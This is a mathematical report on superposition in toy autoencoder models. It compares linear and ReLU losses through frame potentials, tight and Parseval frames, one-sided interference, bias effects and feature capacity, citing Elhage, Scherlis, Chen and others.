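In the smallest example, with two features in one dimension and W = [a b], the loss is σ²(1 + (1 − a² − b²)²). It depends only on a² + b², so every point on the unit circle is optimal. Both [1 0], which drops the second feature, and [1 −1]/√2, which stores both features as a shortened digon, have loss σ². The full-length digon [1 −1] has loss 2σ².

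The same comparison for 400 features in 30 dimensions looks like this:

| Arrangement | Loss in units of σ² | Loss at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 400 | 6.42 |
| 30 perpendicular features, 370 dropped | 370 | 5.94 |
| All 400 as an equal-norm Parseval frame | 370 | 5.94 |
| 30 digons of unit length, 340 features dropped | 400 | 6.42 |
| All 400 as a unit-norm tight frame | 4,933 | 79.1 |

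When F = I, the Gram matrix G is the orthogonal projection of the n-dimensional feature space onto an m-dimensional subspace. The model reproduces deviations from the mean within this subspace and loses those in the other n − m directions. Linear autoencoders normally perform principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, but uncorrelated features of equal variance vary equally in every direction. The loss is therefore the same whichever n − m directions the model discards, which explains the tie.

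For n = m + 1, the model discards a single direction. The shrunken simplex frame, the model that drops one feature, and the tight frames of unequal lengths from the previous section differ only in which direction they discard, so they all have the same loss.

With a separate decoder, all unit-norm tight frames still have the same minimum loss. If the decoder's rows are r_i, the last term of the loss becomes Σ(r_i·w_j)², which Ivanitskiy and colleagues identify as the cross frame potential. Shi and colleagues show that the loss is still at least σ²(n − m), since the product of decoder and encoder has rank at most m. For a unit-norm tight frame, the best separate decoder is Wᵀ multiplied by m/n, which lowers the loss by a factor of n/m. The tied model achieves the same reduction by shortening its feature vectors.

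All Parseval frames give the same total loss, but they can distribute it differently across features. For a Parseval frame, row i of I − G has squared length 1 − ‖w_i‖², so the model explains a fraction ‖w_i‖² of the variance of feature i. These fractions add up to m. A model that drops features explains m of them completely and the others not at all, while an equal-norm frame explains a fraction m/n of each, which is 7.5 per cent for 400 features in 30 dimensions. Such a frame would hardly count as superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition, which requires a decoder to recover every feature to within a tolerance, although all the directions overlap.

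Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is "never optimal" in a linear model. This is slightly too strong when all features are equally important, because superposition can then match the lowest loss achievable without it but cannot go below it. The claim is correct if each feature must have length 1 or 0.

### Which Parseval frame does training reach?

If many arrangements are equally good, the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Under gradient flow on the linear loss, with the bias kept at its best value, W changes in proportion to (I − F)W. This leaves the eigenvectors of F unchanged, while each eigenvalue λ changes at a rate proportional to λ(1 − λ). Positive eigenvalues therefore move towards 1, and zero eigenvalues stay at zero.

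Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, analyse these dynamics for large models with tied weights and no bias. When the training set is much larger than the number of input dimensions and the inputs have equal variance in all directions, each eigenvalue follows the logistic curve

λ(t) = λ(0) / ( λ(0) + (1 − λ(0))e^(−4t) )

in their units of time. Their loss is ‖I − G‖² divided by 2n, and it tends to (n − m)/(2n) for m ≤ n, in agreement with the minimum above.

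If the initial matrix W₀ has rank m, training leads to (W₀W₀ᵀ)^(−1/2)W₀, whose rows are orthonormal and span the same m-dimensional subspace of the feature space as the rows of W₀. With two features in one dimension, for instance, training takes [0.3 −0.1] to about [0.95 −0.32]. The trained model explains 90 per cent of the variance of the first feature and 10 per cent of the variance of the second, only because the first weight started out larger.

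Random initial weights almost never span a subspace made up of coordinate axes, so a linear model trained on uniform features will normally end up with overlapping feature vectors. This overlap has no effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues also find that when every feature is always active (S = 0), nothing favours the individual features in their ReLU model, and it represents arbitrary directions instead. Their estimate of the number of features learned, ‖W‖², is the same with or without overlap, because it equals m for every Parseval frame.

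### What breaks the tie

Unequal importance is enough to rule out superposition. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries √I_i. The loss is σ²‖D − DG‖², and DG has rank at most m. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank at most m to D keeps its m largest entries and replaces the others with zero. The loss is therefore at least σ² times the sum of the n − m smallest importances. A model reaches this bound by storing the m most important features as perpendicular unit vectors. If all importances are positive and the m-th and (m + 1)-th largest differ, no other Gram matrix reaches it.

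With two features of importance 1 and 0.9 in one dimension, [1 0] has loss 0.9σ² and [1 −1]/√2 has loss 0.95σ², so the optimum no longer involves any overlap. Elhage and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 20 features in 5 dimensions, where importance fell by 30 per cent from each feature to the next and the linear model learned the five most important. Saxe and colleagues describe the corresponding result for models with separate encoders and decoders, and credit it to earlier work. In that setting, other selections of modes are also equilibria, but only the selection of the strongest modes is stable.

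Leaving out the bias breaks the tie in a different way. The error then includes the mean input, and the loss becomes

L = σ²‖I − G‖² + (p²/4)‖(I − G)𝟏‖²,

where 𝟏 = (1, 1, ..., 1). The second term vanishes if the model keeps the direction 𝟏, so the best models are now the Parseval frames that do so. This is the opposite of the simplex frame, which discards exactly that direction. For two features in one dimension, the extra term is p²/4 for [1 0], p²/2 for [1 −1]/√2 and zero for [1 1]/√2. The last arrangement is therefore the best, although it gives both features the same direction and cannot tell them apart.

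This probably explains a result that surprised Elhage and colleagues. In a comment published with their report, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free ReLU model exactly for two features in one dimension. When the features were dense and both important, which he called the "confused feature" regime, he found a solution with both weights close to 1/√2. With positive weights and non-negative inputs, the ReLU has no effect, so the model behaves like the linear one and has a lower loss when it keeps the mean. At p = 1, [1 1]/√2 has a loss of 1/12, against 1/3 for [1 0]. The advantage shrinks as density falls, and at p = 0.05 the losses are 0.0160 and 0.0167.

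Correlations between features can make overlap useful even in a linear model. If two features always take the same value, the weights [1 1]/√2 reconstruct both exactly, while [1 0] loses one of them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the general case, in which a linear autoencoder learns the projection onto the principal subspace. If the covariance matrix has rank at most m, the autoencoder can arrange the features so that interference on inactive features disappears. So the indifference result applies only to uncorrelated features, such as those of the uniform toy model.

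### Tightness without superposition

For uniform features, the frame potential explains why a linear model's feature vectors form a tight frame. Among all matrices with the same total squared length, tight frames have the lowest loss, and the term −2‖W‖² sets the frame bound to 1. But the frame potential doesn't favor storing more than m features, since an orthonormal basis with the other features dropped has the same loss.

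The linear loss also fails to explain the lengths of the feature vectors. In the ReLU model, a represented feature has a squared length of about 1, even when it shares a dimension with others. The linear loss would shrink the digon's two vectors to squared length 1/2 and the triangle's three to 2/3. At squared length 1, a digon gives a linear model the same loss as storing neither feature. The ReLU must therefore reduce the loss from interference enough to make such digons worthwhile, and the loss then depends on the sign of each inner product, which the frame potential discards.

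## How does the ReLU change which arrangements are best?

With a ReLU, an overlap between two features causes error on its own only if it pushes an output up. The model can therefore store up to 2m features at full length in m dimensions without error on inputs with a single active feature. To store exactly 2m this way, it has to arrange them as m perpendicular digons, which form a unit-norm tight frame. For other numbers of features, the best arrangement may not be tight, and it can depend on the bias and the distribution of feature values, neither of which is part of the frame potential.

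### The loss by number of active features

Elhage and colleagues analyse the ReLU model by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. In terms of the density p, the loss is

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + ... + pⁿ L_n,

where L_k adds up, over all sets of k features, the average squared error when exactly those features are active. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 20 per cent have one and 2 per cent have two. At low density, L_0 and L_1 therefore dominate.

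L_0 is Σ max(0, b_i)², which only penalises positive biases. The one-feature term is

L_1 = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖w_i‖²x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ ReLU((w_i·w_j)x + b_j)² dx.

The two sums again measure feature benefit and interference, but the interference now falls only on inactive features. At zero bias, everything under the integrals is proportional to x², which has an average of 1/3, so

L_1 = ⅓ [ Σ_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} max(0, w_i·w_j)² ].

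This is the linear loss of the previous section with max(0, w_i·w_j) in place of w_i·w_j. We call the second sum the one-sided potential. For unit vectors the first sum vanishes, and L_1 is one third of the one-sided potential. Negative inner products add nothing to the loss, because they make the output of an inactive feature negative and the ReLU then sets it to zero, which is the correct value.

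Reversing one vector of the equilateral triangle, which leaves the frame potential unchanged, raises the one-sided potential from 0 to 1.

L_1 is a good guide to the whole loss only if few features are active at once. In the main experiment of Elhage and colleagues, with 400 features at p = 0.05, only about one input in 39 million has exactly one active feature. They point out, however, that a feature in a trained model often interferes with only a few others. For a given output, only the number of those few that are active then matters, and it is usually small.

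### The comparison with charges on a sphere

Suppose a fixed number of features have length 1, the rest have length 0, and all biases are zero. The first sum in L_1 is then constant, and training on one-feature inputs amounts to placing points on a sphere to minimise an energy that depends on the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues call this a generalised Thomson problem, and use the comparison to explain why several of the shapes they found, including the square antiprism, are known solutions to the original problem for charges.

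Like charges repel each other at every distance, but under the one-sided potential, unit vectors repel each other only until they are perpendicular. A pair at an angle θ contributes cos²θ if θ is acute and nothing otherwise. The ReLU thus keeps the repulsion in Fickus and Benedetto's frame force and removes the attraction between vectors at obtuse angles.

The comparison with the Thomson problem works best when the sphere is crowded. Six charges on an ordinary sphere settle at the corners of an octahedron, which form three perpendicular digons, and the one-sided potential of six vectors is zero only for this arrangement. With four charges, the tetrahedron is the only solution to the Thomson problem, but the one-sided potential is zero for the tetrahedron, for three perpendicular vectors plus the opposite of one of them, and for many arrangements in between.

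### At most 2m features without positive interference

An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m non-zero vectors if no two of them have a positive inner product. *On Order and Rank of Graphs* (2012) credits this bound to Robert Rankin, who published it in 1955. Fuglede (2014), in *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix*, proves it again and shows that any 2m such vectors must form m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors.

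A projection that Fuglede uses gives a short proof by induction.

1. On a line, at most two non-zero vectors can have a non-positive inner product, one pointing each way.
2. In m dimensions, pick one of the vectors, scale it to length 1 and call it u. Replace every other vector v by its component perpendicular to u, which is v′ = v − (v·u)u.
3. For any two of the other vectors, v′·z′ = v·z − (v·u)(z·u). Both v·u and z·u are non-positive, so their product is non-negative, and v′·z′ is still at most zero.
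4. The projection turns at most one vector into zero. Such a vector must point in the direction −u, and two of them would have a positive inner product with each other.
5. The remaining projections lie in m − 1 dimensions, so there are at most 2(m − 1) of them. Adding u and its possible opposite gives 2m.

If there are exactly 2m vectors, then for every vector u in the set, −u must also be in the set. Any other vector has a non-positive inner product with both u and −u, so it must be perpendicular to them. The vectors therefore form m opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to all the others.

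For n = 2m features of unit length at zero bias, the one-feature term reaches zero only when the features form m perpendicular digons. Their frame operator is 2·I = (n/m)·I, so they are an exact unit-norm tight frame. The minimisers of the one-sided potential therefore also minimise the frame potential, but many other minimisers of the frame potential do not minimise the one-sided potential. For example, two orthonormal bases of the plane minimise the frame potential at any relative angle φ, but their one-sided potential is 2(1 + cos²φ) for φ from 0 to 90 degrees and 2sin²φ for φ from 90 to 180 degrees. It falls steadily from 4, when the bases coincide, to 0, when the vectors are the corners of a square.

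*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports a change at this same point in ReLU autoencoders trained on 12 features whose correlations follow a circular pattern. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature vectors formed a circle, much as in a linear model. With six or more, they formed digons. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 vectors can avoid positive inner products. The match is suggestive, although the uniform loss does not strictly apply because the features were correlated.

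If n is greater than 2m, a model at zero bias must have some positive interference or drop some features. For the equal-importance toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls a representation partial if more than m features share the hidden space while others have lengths near zero, and full if every feature is represented. Storing 2m features as digons and dropping the rest gives L_1 = (n − 2m)/3, compared with n/3 for storing nothing. In the linear model, full-length digons gave no improvement over storing nothing.

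### With fewer features, most of the optima are not tight

Below 2m features, the one-sided potential no longer determines the arrangement. *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (Cox, King and colleagues, 2020) describes every way of placing m + k unit vectors in m dimensions so that no two have a positive inner product, for k from 2 to m. Each arrangement contains at least k mutually perpendicular groups, and each group has exactly one more vector than the number of dimensions it spans. Any remaining vectors are linearly independent and perpendicular to all the groups.

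In the proof, the matrix I − G, whose entries are non-negative, defines a network in which two vectors are connected if they are not perpendicular. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem on non-negative matrices, each connected piece of the network contributes at most one linear dependency between the vectors, with all positive coefficients. But m + k vectors in m dimensions have at least k independent dependencies, so at least k separate pieces must each contribute one.

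For five vectors in three dimensions, Cox and colleagues find two possible forms. One is a digon on an axis with three vectors in the perpendicular plane, which need not be evenly spaced as long as no two are at an acute angle. The other is an octahedron with one corner missing. Sliding a vector around the plane turns one form continuously into the other while the one-sided potential stays at zero.

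None of these arrangements is tight, because the frame operator has eigenvalue 2 along the digon's axis, and tightness requires 5/3. Every tight frame of five unit vectors in three dimensions has at least one pair with a positive inner product, so its one-feature term is above zero. The frame potential and the one-sided potential therefore have no minimiser in common in this case.

The theorem also determines when a tight frame can avoid positive inner products. If an arrangement without positive inner products is tight, every direction has the eigenvalue n/m, which is greater than 1. The arrangement can't have leftover vectors, since their average eigenvalue would be 1. A group of d + 1 vectors in d dimensions has an average eigenvalue of (d + 1)/d, which equals n/m only if d = m/(n − m). So for n between m + 1 and 2m, a tight frame can avoid positive inner products only if m is a multiple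 of n − m, and it then consists of n − m perpendicular simplex frames of equal size. For example, six features in four dimensions can form two perpendicular triangles, but every tight frame of seven features in four dimensions has some positive interference.

For n = m + 1 the simplex frame reaches zero, but so do many other arrangements, because the one-sided potential doesn't fall any further once two vectors are 90 degrees apart. Three features in the plane, for example, reach zero whenever every pair is at least 90 degrees apart. The simplex would be the only best arrangement if the aim were to keep the vectors as far apart as possible, since Rankin also showed that the largest inner product among n unit vectors is at least −1/(n − 1), with equality only for a simplex.

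### Two active features break the tie

When several arrangements have L_1 = 0, the loss on inputs with two active features determines which is best. The calculation in this part is original to this report. It compares the simplex frame with another arrangement of m + 1 features, in which two features form a digon and each of the other m − 1 features has its own dimension, perpendicular to the rest.

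Let features i and j be active, with unit lengths, zero bias and an inner product of −c. Output i is ReLU(x_i − cx_j), so it falls short of x_i by either cx_j or x_i, whichever is smaller. Averaging the square of the shortfall over feature values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 gives

∫₀¹ ( ∫₀^{cy} x² dx + (1 − cy)c²y² ) dy = c²/3 − c³/6.

Output j has the same average error. The inactive outputs receive only negative interference, which the ReLU removes. L_2 is therefore twice the sum of c²/3 − c³/6 over all pairs of features.

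In a simplex frame, each of the m(m + 1)/2 pairs has c = 1/m, and the sum over pairs is

m(m + 1)/2 × ( 1/(3m²) − 1/(6m³) ) = 1/6 + (m − 1)/(12m²).

In the alternative arrangement, only the digon contributes. It has c = 1, so the sum is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. The simplex is therefore worse for every m above 1:

| Features and dimensions | Simplex frame | One digon, other features dedicated |
|---|---|---|
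| 3 in 2 | 3/16 ≈ 0.188 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 4 in 3 | 5/27 ≈ 0.185 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 11 in 10 | 0.174 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |

So at very low density, the non-tight arrangement beats both the triangle and the tetrahedron. This remains true if the lengths can vary. Changing the lengths raises L_1, so the best change is only of order p. It changes the loss by order p³, while the gap between the arrangements is of order p².

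The c³ term causes this result. It arises because the ReLU stops an output from falling below zero, so the error on an active feature can never exceed the feature's own value. This limit reduces the loss most for a digon, because its interference is the strongest. Without the limit, each pair would add c²/3 to the loss, as in the frame potential, and the triangle would be better, with a total loss of 1/4 compared with 1/3 for the digon.

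Elhage and colleagues remark that it "doesn't seem surprising" that an equilateral triangle is the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane. They offer this as an intuition from symmetry, without comparing losses. Their theoretical phase diagram for three features in two dimensions does compare losses, but it includes only dropped features and digons, not the triangle. The triangle appears not to be optimal for uniformly distributed values at low density.

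The margin is small, though. With unit lengths and zero bias, the exact loss is p²(3 + p)/8 for the triangle and p²/3 for the digon with a dedicated feature. At p = 0.05 these are 0.00095 and 0.00083, while a model that drops one of the three features has a loss of 0.016, so most of the gain comes from storing the third feature at all. The triangle is also a local minimum of L_2 among arrangements of three unit vectors, so gradient descent could stop there. But the minimum is very shallow, since narrowing two of the angles by 5 degrees and widening the third by 10 already gives a lower L_2.

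The result also depends on the distribution of feature values. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that their choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary. If active features always have the value 1, the shortfall is c, and each of the two outputs has an error of c². As long as no inner product is positive, L_2 is then the sum of (w_i·w_j)² over ordered pairs, which is the frame potential minus n. So for on/off features, the tied arrangement with the lowest frame potential is best, and that is the simplex frame. The triangle has a loss of 3p²(1 + p)/2 and the digon with a dedicated feature has a loss of 2p², so the triangle is better at densities below one third. The digon's loss matches the result of Shi and colleagues, who find a total risk of 2p² for representing two on/off features in one dimension, compared with p for dropping one of them.

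The simplex frame can therefore be the best arrangement for one dataset but not for another with the same sparsity and equally important features, if the active features vary in strength in only one of them.

### Lengths at zero bias

With more than 2m features at zero bias, some positive interference is unavoidable, and the model can reduce it by shortening the feature vectors. Suppose that all the stored features have the same squared length a, and that for each of them the sum of max(0, cos θ)² over the other features has the same value q. Each feature then contributes

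(1 − a)² + a²q

to 3L_1. The minimum is at

a = 1/(1 + q), with a cost of q/(1 + q).

The unit of this cost is the cost of dropping a feature, since a = 0 gives exactly 1.

The linear model follows the same rule, except that q includes the negative overlaps, which gives the squared length m/n found earlier for tight frames. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps and so allows longer vectors. The vectors in a digon have q = 0 and keep their full length. In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two vectors at 144 degrees. Only the neighbours have positive overlaps, so q = 2cos²72° ≈ 0.19. The best squared length is about 0.84, compared with 0.4 in the linear model, and each feature adds 0.16 to the loss.

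For five features in a plane, the pentagon has a total loss of 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. Two perpendicular digons with the fifth feature dropped have a total loss of 1, so the pentagon is better.

With six features and zero bias, however, the model achieves a lower loss by leaving one out than by representing all six. In a regular hexagon, each vector has two neighbours at 60 degrees, so q = 1/2, the best squared length is 2/3 and each feature adds 1/3 to the loss. The total is 2, the same as for two digons with two features dropped. A pentagon with one feature dropped has a lower total loss of 1.80.

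In each of these arrangements, the stored vectors form an equal-norm tight frame, so tightness cannot explain the ranking. It also does not single out the pentagon among arrangements of five stored features. An equilateral triangle and two perpendicular vectors in the same plane together form a unit-norm tight frame with the same frame potential, 12.5. But at unit length, their one-sided potential is at least 2.27 at any relative rotation, compared with 0.95 for the pentagon.

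Shortening the feature vectors helps less as the features become more crowded. For example, 400 features in 30 dimensions can be arranged as a tight frame in which half of each feature's squared overlap comes from positive inner products. In this case q is about 6.2, each feature adds 0.86 to the loss, and the total loss is 344. Storing 60 of the features as thirty digons and dropping the other 340 gives a slightly lower loss of 340. Without a bias, there would be little reason to store more than 2m features.

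### What a negative bias does

A negative bias removes positive interference more efficiently than shortening the vectors does. In a pentagon of unit vectors, an active feature with value x adds 0.31x to the outputs of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would make these sums zero or negative for every x up to 1, so the ReLU would output zero. But the bias also subtracts 0.31 from the active feature's own output.

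Longer vectors make up for this loss. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain, multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output of the ReLU by α, so the model can cut off the interference and scale the remaining signal back up. They report that the trained biases in several toy-model experiments were small, negative and nearly equal across features.

For on/off features this works perfectly when only one feature is active. Let β be the largest positive cosine between any two of the vectors. With unit vectors and biases of −β, the inactive outputs are zero and the active one is 1 − β. Multiplying the squared lengths and the biases by 1/(1 − β) then raises the active output to 1 and leaves the others at zero. This reconstructs every input with one active feature exactly, for any set of distinct directions, so the one-feature term doesn't constrain the geometry of on/off features when the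 bias is free.

Elhage and colleagues give a similar formula for their pentagons, ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i), and state that the weights compensate in this way for a negative bias. But they define the model with +b, so a negative b_i would make the vectors shorter than 1. The formula gives longer vectors only if the model subtracts the bias, as in the version ReLU(WᵀWx − b) that they use for their phase diagrams. Even then, the derivation for on/off features gives this expression for the squared length rather than the length, and b_i has to be the bias before rescaling.

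When feature values vary between 0 and 1, the best bias is a compromise, because a bias large enough to remove the interference from strong features also erases weak ones. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derive a closed form for the loss on inputs with exactly one active feature, with lengths and biases free. They write the model with +b. In two dimensions, they prove that several regular polygons are critical points of this loss, and they calculate the best length and bias for each.

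Their pentagon has vectors of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. Without the bias, a fully active feature would add 0.42 to each neighbour's output. The bias reduces this to 0.14, and features with values below about two thirds add nothing. Compared with the best pentagon at zero bias, the interference per feature falls from 0.135 to 0.013 in the units used above, while the error in the feature's own value rises only from 0.026 to 0.034. The hexagon needs longer vectors, of length 1.32, and a more negative bias of −0.62.

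The losses that Chen and colleagues report can be converted to the same units, in which dropping a feature costs 1:

| Arrangement in the plane | Zero bias, best length | Best bias and length |
|---|---|---|
| Five features: pentagon | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Five features: two digons, one dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six features: hexagon | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Six features: pentagon, one dropped | 1.80 | 1.24 |
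| Six features: two digons, two dropped | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The bias doesn't lower the digons' loss, because they have no positive interference to remove. It cuts the pentagon's loss by 70 per cent. The hexagon's loss, which was higher than that of a pentagon with one dropped feature, becomes clearly lower. A model with a bias can therefore reduce its loss by storing more than 2m features, and the number it stores depends on how much interference the bias can remove.

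The figures for dropped features assume that their biases are not positive. Chen and colleagues also allow a dropped feature to have a bias of 1/12, which lowers the loss of the pentagon with one dropped feature to 1.11, still above the hexagon's. In the full toy model, a bias that large would add substantially to the loss at low density, because most inputs then have no active features and L_0 penalises every positive bias.

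The hexagon's advantage contradicts a remark by Elhage and colleagues that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. Density may explain the disagreement. When two features at 120 degrees are active in a hexagon, both add to the output of the feature between them, and a bias chosen for one active feature cannot cancel the sum. If we keep the lengths and biases of Chen and colleagues and add the two-feature term, a rough calculation gives an L_2 of about 6.1 for the hexagon and 4.2 for the pentagon with one dropped feature. The pentagon is then better above a density of about 0.06. Elhage and colleagues used a density of 0.05 for their trained pentagons, which is close enough that small differences in density, or in how well the training run minimised the loss, could determine which shape appears.

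## Why do features split into separate tight blocks?

When Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on equally important features, the feature vectors often separated into small groups, such as digons and triangles, in mutually perpendicular subspaces. This split isn't explained by the model using all of its capacity, which is one proposed explanation. Full capacity requires the features to form orthogonal tight blocks, but a single tight frame that fills the whole hidden space is also a tight block. Whether several small blocks are better than one large one depends on how quickly the loss grows as two features overlap more. If it grows more slowly than the square of the overlap, a few large overlaps add less loss than many small ones, so small blocks give a lower loss. The frame potential uses exactly the square, so it is the same for both arrangements.

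### The share of a dimension that each feature has

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

The sum includes j = i, so D_i is at most 1. It equals 1 when w_i is perpendicular to every other feature vector, and it falls as the overlaps grow. If w_i is zero, D_i is defined as 0. Multiplying all of W by a constant leaves every D_i unchanged.

In a digon of unit vectors, each feature's squared inner products with all the features, including itself, sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so each feature has half a dimension. In a triangle the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension. In an equal-norm tight frame with squared length a, the frame operator is (na/m)·I. The sum is then w_iᵀFw_i = na²/m, and D_i = m/n, so the n features share the m dimensions equally. The arrangement of the features can't be safely inferred from D_i,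 because every vector in a digon has a D_i of 1/2, and so does every vector in a pair of orthonormal bases of the plane at any relative angle.

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity the capacity of a feature. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity. Scherlis and colleagues also give theirs a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between x_i and w_i·h, the model's output for feature i before the bias and the ReLU. For a digon, this readout therefore explains half of the feature's variance.

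### The capacity bound

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the D_i add up to at most the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span. Their proof compares each D_i with the feature's leverage score,

τ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i.

The pseudoinverse F⁺ undoes F within the span of the features and sends every direction perpendicular to that span to zero. If the features span the whole hidden space, F⁺ is the ordinary inverse of F.

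1. The leverage scores add up to the rank. Their sum is the trace of F⁺Σw_iw_iᵀ = F⁺F. This matrix projects onto the span of the features, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the subspace it projects onto.
2. No D_i exceeds its leverage score. Let y = F^(1/2)w_i and z = (F⁺)^(1/2)w_i. Then y·z = ‖w_i‖², ‖y‖² = w_iᵀFw_i and ‖z‖² = τ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)τ_i, and dividing by w_iᵀFw_i gives D_i ≤ τ_i.
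3. Adding up over the features gives Σ D_i ≤ rank W ≤ m.
4. The sum equals the rank only if D_i = τ_i for every non-zero w_i, which requires y and z to be parallel. If y = λ_iz, multiplying both sides by F^(1/2) gives Fw_i = λ_iw_i. Conversely, every eigenvector of F satisfies D_i = τ_i.

The leverage score is also the fraction of the variance of x_i that the best linear readout of h can explain. Scherlis and colleagues suggest this without checking it, but it follows from a short calculation. Since h has covariance matrix σ²F and its covariance with x_i is σ²w_i, linear regression explains a fraction w_iᵀF⁺w_i of the variance. Step 2 therefore means that reading along w_i cannot explain more of the variance than the best linear readout. The two explain the same amount exactly when w_i is an eigenvector of F.

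### Full capacity means a critical point

The earlier condition for a critical point of the frame potential, Fw_i = λ_iw_i, applies to vectors of any fixed lengths. So a model whose D_i sum to m is at a critical point, and its features split by eigenvalue into orthogonal tight blocks. Within a block with eigenvalue λ_k, each feature has D_i = ‖w_i‖²/λ_k, and these values sum to the block's dimension.

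A critical point can use the full capacity without minimizing the frame potential. In the triangle with a perpendicular digon, D_i is 2/3 for three vectors and 1/2 for the other two. These add up to 3, the number of dimensions, but the frame potential is 8.5, above the minimum of 25/3. Of the eight values listed earlier for critical points of five unit vectors in three dimensions, four (25/3, 8.5, 9 and 11) belong to arrangements that span the space, and all of these arrangements use the full capacity.

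For unit vectors, it is easy to see what else a minimiser needs. The frame potential is then Σ 1/D_i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

FP(W) = Σ 1/D_i ≥ n²/Σ D_i ≥ n²/m.

The left-hand inequality holds with equality only if all the D_i are the same, and the right-hand one only if they add up to m. A minimiser of the frame potential therefore uses all the capacity and divides it equally among the features.

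Trained weights can satisfy these conditions only approximately, and a total close to m is only weak evidence of blocks. Ivanov and colleagues show that if every eigenvalue of F lies between λ₋ and λ₊, then each D_i falls short of its leverage score by a fraction of at most ((λ₊ − λ₋)/(λ₊ + λ₋))². For eigenvalues between 1.5 and 2, this bound is 1/49, so the total is within about 2 per cent of the rank even if no feature vector is an eigenvector.

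They also bound how much of the capacity can belong to features that don't fit into a block. If the total capacity is 2 per cent below its maximum, features whose capacities are at least 10 per cent below their leverage scores can hold at most a fifth of the total leverage. Their 3,200 training runs came close to full capacity, but so do random vectors when n is much larger than m.

Even exact saturation does not determine the number of blocks. Ivanov and colleagues group features by eigenvalue, so thirty perpendicular digons, which all have eigenvalue 2, count as a single group. A tight frame of 60 vectors that cannot be split into perpendicular parts also counts as a single group.

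### The frame potential doesn't favour splitting

Suppose that the unit vectors form tight blocks that together span the space, with n_k vectors in m_k dimensions. As before, the frame potential is Σ n_k²/m_k, and it exceeds the minimum by the squared distance between F and (n/m)·I:

Σ n_k²/m_k − n²/m = Σ m_k (n_k/m_k − n/m)².

The ratio n_k/m_k is the redundancy of block k. The excess is zero if all blocks have the same redundancy and positive otherwise. A mix of digons and triangles therefore never minimises the potential, while blocks of equal redundancy have the same potential as a single large tight frame.

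For example, with 60 features in 30 dimensions, thirty digons and an undivided unit-norm tight frame both have a frame potential of 120. By the earlier count, a tight frame of this size has 29 × 29 = 841 free parameters, and the thirty digons are a single arrangement in this family, up to signs and the order of the features. If training minimised only the frame potential, it would be very unlikely to arrive at thirty digons.

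### A model that forms one large block

Scherlis and colleagues studied a model that does form a single large block. It computes Wx, squares each of the m hidden values, and adds them up together with a bias. Its output is one number, xᵀGx + b, and its target is Σ v_ix_i², where v_i sets the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, which is larger for sparser features. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes a value spread uniformly over an interval centred on zero, κ = 9/(5p), or 36 at p = 0.05. With the best bias, the loss is

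(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)².

These are the feature benefit and interference of the linear toy model, with different weights. If κ = 3 and every v_i is 1, the loss is exactly 2‖I − G‖², so all Parseval frames have the same loss, as in the linear model. Larger values of κ put more weight on the lengths. For a feature with v_i = 1 and half a dimension, the squared length that minimizes the loss is 1/2 at κ = 3 and about 0.95 at κ = 36.

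If a_i is the squared length of w_i, the interference terms for feature i add up to a_i²/D_i − a_i². The loss therefore depends on W only through the lengths and the D_i. Raising any D_i lowers the loss at a rate of 2(a_i/D_i)², so the optimum uses the full capacity. When κ is above 3, each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, which favours sharing dimensions. When κ is below 3, each increase helps more than the last, and each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

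At the optimum, a_i/D_i must be the same for all features with D_i strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another could improve the solution. In a tight block, a_i/D_i is the eigenvalue λ_k. So all features that share dimensions have the same eigenvalue and together form one tight frame, usually with vectors of unequal length.

Scherlis and colleagues also described every matrix that uses the full capacity, four years before the theorem of Ivanov and colleagues. They call such matrices block-semi-orthogonal. After a rotation of the hidden space and a reordering of the features, W consists of separate blocks, each a multiple of a matrix with orthonormal rows, or a scaled Parseval frame. They proved that a single block can realise any set of D_i between 0 and 1 that add up to m. With several blocks, the choice of D_i is more restricted, because those in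 each block must add up to that block's dimension, which is a whole number.

This explains the large block when the v_i differ. The best D_i then also differ, and a smaller group of them will rarely add up to a whole number. A single block forces the squared lengths to be proportional to the D_i, but the quadratic loss favours this proportion anyway. If all the v_i are equal, a single block has no real advantage. For n = 2m, perpendicular digons and an undivided tight frame can have the same lengths and D_i, and therefore the same loss.

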